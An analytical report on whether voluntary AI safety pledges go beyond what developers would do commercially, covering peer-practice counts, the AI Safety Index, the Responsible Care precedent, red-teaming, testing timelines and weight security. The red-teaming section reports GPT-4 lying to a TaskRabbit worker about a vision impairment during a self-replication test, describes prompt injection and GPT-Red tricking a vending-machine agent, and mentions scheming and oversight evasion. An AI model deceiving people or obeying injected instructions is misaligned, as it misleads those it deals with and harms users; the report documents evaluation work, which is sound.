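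The result for safety evaluations is fragile. The five companies that report them are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An analyst testing whether OpenAI's reporting goes beyond common practice should leave OpenAI out of the count, since a firm isn't its own peer. That leaves four of fifteen, or 27%, which still counts as common. Changing one of those four scores to zero would leave three of fifteen, or exactly 20%, and OpenAI's reporting would then pass as additional.

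Such a change is plausible. Amazon received its point for reporting that it had evaluated its model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while Anthropic received its point for publishing results for risks such as cyberattacks. A scorer who required detailed results might treat the two differently. The researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all their scores, so one doubtful score would not be surprising.

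The comparison also depends on which companies are chosen as peers. Several of the sixteen, such as Palantir and Salesforce, are not frontier developers and would not be expected to test for the same dangers. Six of the sixteen belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for firms that build the most capable models. Five of those six report safety evaluations, so a developer that adopted the practice today would not stand out much among them.

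Full red-teaming is rare enough to pass the count, but so rare that the pledge may have had little effect on it. All sixteen companies had promised to give the listed risks significant attention. If only two did full red-teaming, the pledge can have caused it in at most two companies. The other fourteen may have done it without reporting it, or they may have signed the pledge without changing their practice.

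### A peer group with nobody in it

These counts break an important part of the offset rule by including signatories. The CDM leaves out credited projects, which are the equivalent of signatories here. All sixteen companies have signed, so excluding signatories would make N_all zero and the formula would divide by zero.

The right comparison group is developers that didn't sign the pledge. Few were left because the leading American companies had signed, and most of the remaining developers soon signed something else.

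In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Nine had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, the French developer Mistral, the Emirati company G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. An analyst studying the White House commitments could have used these four as a comparison group for less than a year before they signed a safety pledge too.

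### What the Seoul signatories were already doing

A simpler test than counting how many peer companies follow a practice is to compare each promise with what the signatories were doing on the day they signed. Parts of the Seoul text differ greatly on this test.

One part restates what the companies called current best practices, including red-teaming, security for model weights, marking AI-generated content and public reporting. The list follows the White House commitments almost item by item, so it added no new written commitments for the nine companies that had already signed those.

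In the Seoul text, the companies mainly promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They agreed to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and name the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had documents of this kind, so the promise to publish added little for them, though it could add a lot for the other thirteen companies.

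Two further promises, to keep investing in risk management and to assign enough staff and resources to it, are too general to compare with earlier practice, because almost any company could say it was already doing both.

Even a comparison on the day of signing can set the baseline too high. Google published its framework only days before the summit, possibly because it knew what it was about to sign. If so, the framework was an early effect of the pledge. Carbon regulators can ask a developer for evidence of when it first considered credits, but outsiders seldom have such records for an AI company.

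The following months provide better evidence. Wildeford reports in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all published frameworks around the French summit in February 2025, which was the pledge's deadline. None of the five had one in May 2024. Customer demand does not easily explain that timing, because it had no reason to peak in the same month at a social network, a cloud provider and an Emirati developer. The pledge probably affected at least when these companies published, but the timing does not show whether they would have published eventually without it, or whether the frameworks changed how they build models.

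### The AI Safety Index

The broadest recent survey is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

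The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. They graded the companies against fixed standards, not against one another, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades for each area on a scale from 0 to 4.3, then averaged the areas.

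The table adds whether each company signed the two collective pledges and whether it has published a safety framework.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Signed White House | Signed Seoul | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
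| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | Yes | No |

The four companies that signed the White House commitments each score higher than all five that didn't, with averages of 2.07 and 0.64 respectively. A supporter of voluntary pledges could easily present this as proof that the pledges work.

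Part of the gap between signatories and other companies is circular, because pledging itself raises a company's score on the index. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company joined a voluntary scheme, signed a statement or answered the institute's own questionnaire. On safety frameworks, signing a relevant commitment raised the scores of companies that had published nothing. Signatories also lead on risk assessment, where the grades are a better guide because the institute asked the experts to consider tests that companies had carried out and to ignore promises.

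The gap still can't show what the pledge caused. The four signatories are well-funded American companies that were among the leaders in 2023. Of the other five, three are Chinese and one is French. The five may test less because they have less money, have weaker models or are subject to different laws, and they might have tested just as little if they had signed.

The Seoul commitments allow a slightly better comparison because the promise is specific. Five of the seven signatories in the index have published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories has. This difference could easily arise by chance. Four of the nine companies have no framework, so in 6 of the 36 possible pairs of companies, neither company has one. If signing had no connection with publishing, both non-signatories would lack a framework one time in six.

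Three of the five signatories with frameworks had them before they signed, so they don't belong in the comparison. Without them, two of the four remaining signatories published frameworks, and neither of the two non-signatories did. Chance alone would produce this result 40% of the time.

Nationality also predicts which companies have published a framework better than the pledge does. Guessing that every company except the Chinese ones has a framework gives the right answer for eight of the nine, with Mistral the only mistake. Guessing from the list of Seoul signatories gives the right answer for seven. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese developers work under binding rules and official technical standards, which may help explain why they make fewer voluntary commitments. Under the offset rules, this difference in regulation is an essential distinction between Chinese and American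 developers.

Only two companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have signed neither pledge. Article 6.4 requires at least three, so the index can't support a formal peer count for the Seoul promise. A wider search could add smaller developers that never signed, but they would resemble Anthropic or Google even less.

Repeating the survey helps only a little. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier, Anthropic scored 2.64 and xAI 1.23. Anthropic's score has hardly changed since, while xAI's has fallen by almost half. xAI also left the questionnaire unanswered for the first time, so some of its decline may be due to the missing answers. The institute says it can't always distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true.

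The index may also change the company practices it measures. The Future of Life Institute publishes it to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". If companies improve because they dislike bad grades, that improvement is part of the commercial baseline and should not be credited to any pledge.

### Members and non-members in the chemical industry

The chemical industry provides a much better test of a voluntary pledge. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against chemical companies in general. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% ten years earlier. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

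Responsible Care resembled today's AI pledges in several ways. Its codes required companies to run certain programmes but set no pollution targets. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members over ten years. It covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. American law required all these plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners had joined. The reports began in 1987, so King and Lenox could see how both groups behaved before the programme existed.

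Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted each release by toxicity, counting a pound of arsenic as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's releases were above or below the amount they estimated was normal that year for a plant of its size and line of business. For each firm, they averaged these differences across its plants and tracked the average from year to year.

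An invented example shows the advantage of this design. Suppose researchers know how many staff-weeks AI developers spent testing each model before and after some of them signed a pledge.

| Group | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Non-signatories | 20 | 35 | +15 |

A survey taken after the pledge would find a gap of 25 staff-weeks and might credit all of it to signing. A study of the signatories alone would credit 20. But testing was increasing everywhere, and non-signatories added 15 staff-weeks with no pledge at all. Only the remaining five can be additional:

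effect = (60 − 40) − (35 − 20) = 5

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had signed.

In their main analysis, King and Lenox found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to the normal level for their industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with its own record, but that test has little power because it depends entirely on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They concluded cautiously that the programme had not made its members improve faster, and avoided a strong claim that it had slowed them down.

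Toxic emissions across the industry, weighted the same way, fell by almost half over the ten years. Without non-members for comparison, an observer could have credited the fall in members' emissions to their promise to cut pollution. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, which are commercial motives.

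King and Lenox also found that large firms and firms with well-known names were more likely to join, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join, and may have wanted the cover of a respected programme. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) calls this problem adverse selection and discusses it alongside moral hazard, where a firm joins and then makes less effort because nobody checks.

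Unlike the companies that joined Responsible Care, the early AI signatories seem to have had good practices before they signed. A single survey would therefore make Responsible Care look harmful and the White House commitments look effective, even if neither had changed anything.

The chemical study also has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. Emissions also reflect only some of what the codes covered, and members may have done better in other areas, such as preparing for emergencies. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped more outside its membership than within it, perhaps by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to firms that hadn't joined. If so, subtracting the non-members'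 progress hides a benefit of the programme.

Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle, a defender of the programme could point critics to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. He argues that successful schemes often use third parties to check compliance and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

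Nobody can yet run the same test on an AI pledge, because AI has no equivalent of the toxic release reports. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. New laws may eventually provide some data. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours. Both rules apply whether or not a developer has made a pledge. But they came after the White House and Seoul commitments, so they provide no record of the years before those commitments.

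### When peers copy each other

Even if an analyst found enough AI developers outside a pledge, the peer count would be harder to interpret than it is for wind farms. When several investors build wind farms without credits, each has risked its own money on a separate judgement that the project pays. AI developers watch a handful of rivals closely and often adopt a practice because a competitor has it. If five companies have similar frameworks, four may have copied the first, so the count gives little evidence of whether the practice would pay for itself.

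Imitation can also lower safety standards. The Future of Life Institute reports that the leading developers have weakened their promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer described the industry's rule as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Under such a rule, a company's conduct partly determines what its peers do, so their behaviour isn't independent evidence of what the company would otherwise have done.

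A shared practice may also be the result of an earlier pledge. Wildeford writes that safety standards usually begin as internal policies at a few companies, then become a collective promise, then normal practice, which a legislature may write into law. Safety frameworks have followed this path quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had them by May 2024, and at least five other companies did by February 2025. In 2026 the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were publishing fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

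If we counted the companies that have safety frameworks today, the Seoul pledge would seem to add nothing to normal practice, but a count in April 2024 would have found only two or three. The fairest time to count is just before companies knew they would be asked to sign. A count today shows only whether the pledge still adds anything, and laws now require much of what it contains.

The opposite error occurs when hardly any companies do anything. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it examined. In such a trial, researchers give some volunteers access to a model and compare their performance with a control group's on tasks related to causing serious harm. A developer that ran one trial with a dozen students would easily pass the peer count, because none of its eight peers had done the same, even though the trial might be too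 small to detect anything.

When standards are low across the industry, a peer count makes modest efforts look exceptional, so it is useful to read the count alongside the index's fixed grading scale. On that scale, Anthropic leads the field by a clear margin but earns only a C+. A peer count also gives the same result for a rare but trivial measure as for a rare and demanding one. To tell them apart, the analyst has to go back to the cost test and find out what the firm gives up in money, time or sales.

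## Red-teaming and testing before release

Companies that signed the White House commitments agreed that red-teaming is "essential for building successful products", according to the text of the pledge, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They also agreed that it guards against threats to national security. Both can be true, because red-teaming includes three kinds of test, and they bring a developer very different returns:

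- tests for faults that customers meet, such as wrong answers, leaked data and agents that outsiders can hijack;
- tests for misuse, in which a model does what its user wants and other people suffer, for example by helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack;
- tests for models that act against their developers' intentions, for example by deceiving the people who supervise them or copying themselves to another computer.

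In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) asked what companies gain from different kinds of safety research. They expected work on robustness, a model's ability to handle unfamiliar or hostile input, to be vital for selling AI in high-stakes settings. They saw much weaker incentives to study power-seeking, a model's tendency to gather money, access or influence without being asked. Most of that danger lies in the future, so the work does little for a company's reputation today, and curbing the tendency might make a product less useful.

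Delaney and colleagues categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and counted ten on robustness and three on power-seeking. The true gap may be wider, because companies have good reason to leave robustness research unpublished so that attackers can't use it.

### What OpenAI tested before it pledged anything to the White House

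OpenAI had already run all three kinds of test when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and worked with more than 50, in fields including law, healthcare, chemistry and nuclear risk, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*.

Some of this work plainly improved the product. In OpenAI's tests of how often the model made things up, the launch version scored 19 percentage points better than its predecessor on open-ended questions. In a launch statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, OpenAI said six months of work, drawing partly on its adversarial testing, had produced its best results yet on factual accuracy and following instructions.

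Other tests had no such commercial benefit. Red-teamers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines questions about weapons, and found that using the model sometimes saved several hours of research without losing accuracy. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and gave it tasks such as installing a language model on a new server. In one task, the model needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves. The test was preliminary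 because ARC could not train the model further for the task and did not have access to the final version, which was better at solving problems.

The White House pledge can't have started red-teaming at most of the companies that signed it. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported in July 2023 that most signatories already red-teamed their models internally. OpenAI had also used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). With the pledge, all the signatories newly promised to let outside experts test their systems before release. If the red-teaming pledge added anything on the day of signing, it was probably outside testing at companies that had not yet tried it.

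Prior practice shows less about the commercial baseline, because ARC's test was unlikely to attract many subscribers. In the system card, OpenAI said it spent six months on safety work before the launch partly because it feared that a race between developers would erode safety standards. It had already promised in its Charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. ARC's test may therefore have come from OpenAI's founding mission or from this earlier promise. Either way, a pledge could still keep such tests going later under commercial pressure.

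OpenAI expanded its testing after it signed the pledge. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o in 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. The increase is only weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, since OpenAI also had more customers by then and the new model handled speech.

### GPT-Red and the market for agents that resist hijacking

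In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent that reads them obeys as if its user had written them. The agent might then send the user's files to the attacker. Nikhil Kandpal, an OpenAI researcher, told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that "the risk surface grows and the blast radius also grows" as companies use models for more tasks.

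Kandpal and his colleagues built GPT-Red, a model that looks for such attacks automatically. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company trained it against a group of defender models in simulated workplaces. In each scenario, GPT-Red controlled one piece of the text a defender would read, such as part of a file or a banner on a web page. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red could earn rewards only by finding new attacks.

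OpenAI then had GPT-Red and human red-teamers attack GPT-5.1, one of its older models, in scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. These percentages count scenarios, not individual attempts, which favours an attacker that can keep trying, and one of GPT-Red's makers describes it as "extremely persistent". The figures also come from OpenAI's evaluation of its own system.

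A smaller experiment shows the commercial value of red-teaming. OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026, and reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against the new model. But about 3.8% of a stronger set of attacks still succeed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. If these stronger attacks succeeded independently of each other, an attacker who tried 100 of them would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

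GPT-Red's training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which refine a model after it has learned from a mass of text. OpenAI calls this an "unprecedented amount of compute dedicated purely for improving safety". GPT-Red does badly on the cost test because the effort pays, though it would rank near the top if additionality were judged by the size of the effort. Few businesses will let an agent read their email if anyone who writes to them can take control of the agent. OpenAI noted in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that its browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more of its users' work. OpenAI also found that the hardened model lost no ordinary ability, so customers don't have to accept a less capable product to get the protection.

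A pledge to test agents for hijacking would probably add little. The peer-practice test also supports this conclusion, though the evidence is thin. The Decoder compares GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining weakness with that of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released eight months earlier, so Anthropic seems to have achieved similar protection without GPT-Red. A pledge might still add something for attacks that customers can't detect, such as the quiet copying of data.

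### Tests for weapons and a delayed release

Developers have almost no sales incentive to test for misuse, but Delaney and colleagues found other commercial reasons to do it. A company can use good results to claim that its models are safe, may need them to satisfy regulators, and benefits from designing the tests before somebody else does. All of these reasons favour tests that the model is likely to pass. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may make their evaluations too easy, and that outside testers may do the same to win more work from those companies. The commercial baseline therefore probably includes some testing for weapons risks, but not a demanding test whose result could delay a launch.

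Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports that in February 2025 members of Anthropic's safety team warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, and rivals were rushing out their own. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful.

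The delay's direct cost was modest. Anthropic was projecting annual revenue of $2 billion by April 2025, twice as much as four months earlier, so a week of sales in February was worth between $19 million and $38 million. Most of that income would have continued during the delay, because customers could still buy older models. Anthropic had more at stake in a funding round that was about to close and valued the company at more than $61 billion. If the delay had lowered that valuation by 0.1%, the loss would have been larger than a week's sales. But investors also had reason to fear a launch that went badly wrong, so caution had some commercial value.

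Bloomberg also quoted sceptics who suspect that talk of danger is a way to make AI seem more powerful. On that view, even the delay was partly advertising. This is hard to rule out, though a company that only wanted publicity could have announced the danger without holding back the product.

The extra week probably went beyond what Anthropic would have done for commercial reasons alone. The most likely cause was Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It requires stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. If those safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic must take a temporary measure, such as weakening the model or delaying its release. The White House commitments contain no such rule. Amodei's convictions could also explain the decision, and one case isn't enough to tell whether they or the policy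 led to it.

OpenAI may have cut back on this kind of testing. In April 2025, some unnamed OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which relays a Financial Times report. However, that August OpenAI had the non-profit SecureBio and two government institutes examine GPT-5 for biological risks. Only two of the sixteen companies that signed the White House pledge had shown evidence of testing for every danger it lists.

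### Tests for models that act against their developers' intentions

Outside testers now look for deception much more thoroughly than ARC could in 2022. For GPT-5, OpenAI brought in outside teams to study long unsupervised work, scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate) and attempts to escape oversight, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the non-profit METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw notes that the models write while working through a problem.

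Testing a model before release can be too late if the model deceives its supervisors, because it can do damage as soon as the developer's own staff start using it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, records that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company. xAI and Z.ai reported that their outside tests came before wide internal deployment.

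By a rough count from the same comparison, three of the eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai) reported outside tests for scheming or deception. Under the CDM formula, a fourth company would make the practice common. Google DeepMind's outside tests of "autonomous systems" might qualify, depending on how one reads that phrase.

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside safety testing for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose developers signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. It also found none for Llama 4, although Meta signed both. The White House commitments may not have required such testing for Llama 4, because they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means the date of each release, a company whose models stay slightly behind the leader's never has to test them under these commitments.

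The cost test gives a clearer result for now. Testing for deception and self-copying brings in little revenue, so serious work on it mostly goes beyond what companies would do for commercial reasons. That baseline is likely to rise as more customers use agents, because an agent that hides its mistakes from its developer will also hide them from customers.

### How long testers get

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM reports that some new models were tested for less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Both accounts mention pressure from rivals.

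The six months for GPT-4 covered safety research and fixes as well as testing, so the contrast exaggerates the change. A better comparison is how long particular outside testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these figures from developers' and testers' reports. Miclchen used an AI model to compile them and checked only some of its work.

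| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
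| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures show that testing periods were short but did not steadily shrink. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days to three weeks between September 2024 and August 2025, then fell to two weeks. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models fell to three working days in early 2026. The longest periods come from companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4 but didn't name its testers, which makes the claim hard to check.

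Almost all of these tests are shorter than experts recommend. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most serious risks. With three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on schedule.

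Tests may be short for reasons other than commercial pressure. Testers can reuse last year's methods on a similar model, and a version they receive a month early may differ from the one customers get. But developers also have a strong financial reason to hurry. Published accounts of testing give its length much more often than its price. Google DeepMind, for example, pays its outside testers, but the Future of Life Institute's comparison doesn't include the amount.

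A pledge to delay a launch until testers finish can cost a developer far more than a pledge to hire them. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 testers each cost $10,000 a week and a new model will earn its developer an extra $10 million a week. Four weeks of testing costs $800,000 in fees. If the launch has to wait for the testers, the developer also postpones $40 million in income, which is fifty times the fees.

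Competition has probably shortened the testing that companies would do for commercial reasons alone, although the evidence comes mainly from the Financial Times' unnamed sources. The White House commitments did nothing to prevent this because they set no minimum testing time. A company that tested for six months before signing could test for six days afterwards and still keep its promise.

### Which promises would go beyond the baseline

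A promise of outside access adds little to existing practice if the company chooses the testers and decides what they see. OpenAI invited outside testers years before it had to, and such testing helps a company claim its models are safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to the interface that ordinary customers use. Some companies already go further. OpenAI gave certain GPT-5 testers a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, which let them measure what a criminal could do after defeating the safeguards. A pledge would exceed this practice if it guaranteed such access to testers the company hadn't picked, including any who had embarrassed it before.

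A fixed minimum testing time more clearly goes beyond what a developer would do for commercial reasons, because the delay hurts most when a rival is about to launch. Twenty working days would be longer than any test in the table. But a separate pledge of the same length would add nothing for a company that already follows the European code.

Companies can have commercial reasons to publish test results. OpenAI published many of GPT-4's alarming answers before any pledge required it, often beside the launch version's polite refusals, which also helped advertise its fixes. Companies have less reason to let outside testers publish findings that the company can't edit. OpenAI requires its approval for reports on tests before release, and Anthropic and xAI may review or redact what their testers write. Google DeepMind's own staff write up its testers' results. Of the companies in the Future of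 Life Institute's comparison, Z.ai reports the most permissive rule, which lets testers publish without approval once the model is released. A pledge to match that rule would require most American developers to do more than they do now.

A pledge that gave testers the power to stop a release would go furthest beyond what companies do for commercial reasons, but the White House commitments give no one that power. Amodei decided how long to delay Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 did not affect its launch date. A developer that agreed not to release a model until a named tester had finished would give up control of its schedule, which neither customers nor courts currently push it to do.

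Promises to test models before release would be easier to check if companies made them early and in detail. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that developers state before training begins which outside bodies will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Anyone could then compare the plan with what happened, and see whether the developer reduced the testing when a competitor announced a launch.

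## Protecting model weights from theft

Companies have an obvious commercial reason to protect model weights, because the weights are their product. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But it estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned investors that hackers working for states might steal its secrets, and that people might take jobs at the company under false identities to do so.

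The White House commitments of 2023 relied on companies' commercial interest in protecting their weights. Companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to guard them against insiders as they would their most valuable trade secrets. A company that does this gives its weights roughly the protection it would choose anyway for commercial reasons.

The commercial motive to protect model weights is weaker than the training costs suggest, because a developer still has its own copy after a theft. It loses sales only if the thief competes for its customers. A foreign intelligence service that uses the model to plan cyberattacks doesn't compete for them, and the victims of those attacks may never have bought anything from the developer. To recover damages, they would have to persuade a court that the developer, itself the victim of a crime, should pay for what the thief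 did.

Those victims could suffer serious harm. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on protecting AI data centres, points out in *Security* that a thief can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The developer also can't monitor what a stolen copy does. In Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Stolen weights therefore soon lose much of their commercial value, but a model that can help someone build a weapon keeps that ability after customers move on to a newer one.

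### How much security pays for itself

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of security spending in 2002 that can measure this gap. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains it using three quantities:

- v is the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing more on security.
- L is the loss if a breach happens, so v × L is the expected loss.
- z is the extra amount the firm spends.

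Let p(z) be the chance of a breach that remains after the firm spends z. More spending lowers this chance, but each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, and no amount brings it to zero. The firm's net gain is

(v − p(z)) × L − z

As with the commercial baseline, the firm does best if it stops when one more dollar would save only a dollar.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of p(z), the best amount is never more than v × L / e, or about 37% of the expected loss (e is the mathematical constant 2.718). One simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose each dollar removes the same fraction k of the remaining chance, so that p(z) = v × e^(−kz). Setting the saving from the last dollar equal to one dollar gives

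z* = ln(k × v × L) / k

Dividing z* by the expected loss gives ln(x) / x, where x = k × v × L. This ratio peaks at 1/e, or about 0.37, when x = e. The firm buys little security when it is ineffective, because it is poor value, and also when it is very effective, because a small amount removes most of the danger.

Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance each year that its model weights are stolen, which would cost it $4 billion. Its expected loss is $400 million a year. Spending z million dollars a year on security reduces the chance to 10% / (1 + z/100), so the first $100 million halves it. A theft would also do $32 billion of harm to other people, which brings the total loss to $36 billion. The table gives yearly amounts in millions of dollars.

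| Security spending | Chance of theft | Firm's expected loss | Firm's loss plus spending | Everyone's expected loss | Everyone's loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 400 | 400 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 5% | 200 | 300 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| 200 | 3.3% | 133 | 333 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| 500 | 1.7% | 67 | 567 | 600 | 1,100 |

The firm does best by spending $100 million a year, which is 25% of its expected loss. The best amount for society as a whole is $500 million, so a pledge would have to add $400 million a year to close the gap. A pledge to spend $200 million would close a quarter of the gap. It would cost the firm $33 million a year after subtracting the theft losses it avoids, and would spare other people $533 million of expected harm. Spending $500 million would leave the firm $267 million a year worse off than spending $100 million.

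Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later extended the model to outside harm by replacing L, the firm's own loss, with the sum of that loss and everyone else's. The ceiling is then 37% of the combined expected loss, which in the example raises it from $147 million to $1.3 billion. The extension doesn't give the firm a reason to spend the extra money.

For a real developer, even the private loss is very uncertain. Anthropic's market value settled at around $1.3 trillion after it listed its shares in November 2026, according to TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI*. If a theft cut the value of a company that size by 1%, the loss would be $13 billion, and the example's other assumptions would give a baseline of $261 million a year. If the theft cut the value by 0.1%, the baseline would be $14 million a year. A pledge to spend $200 million would add nothing to the baseline in the first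 case and $186 million in the second.

### Limits of the model

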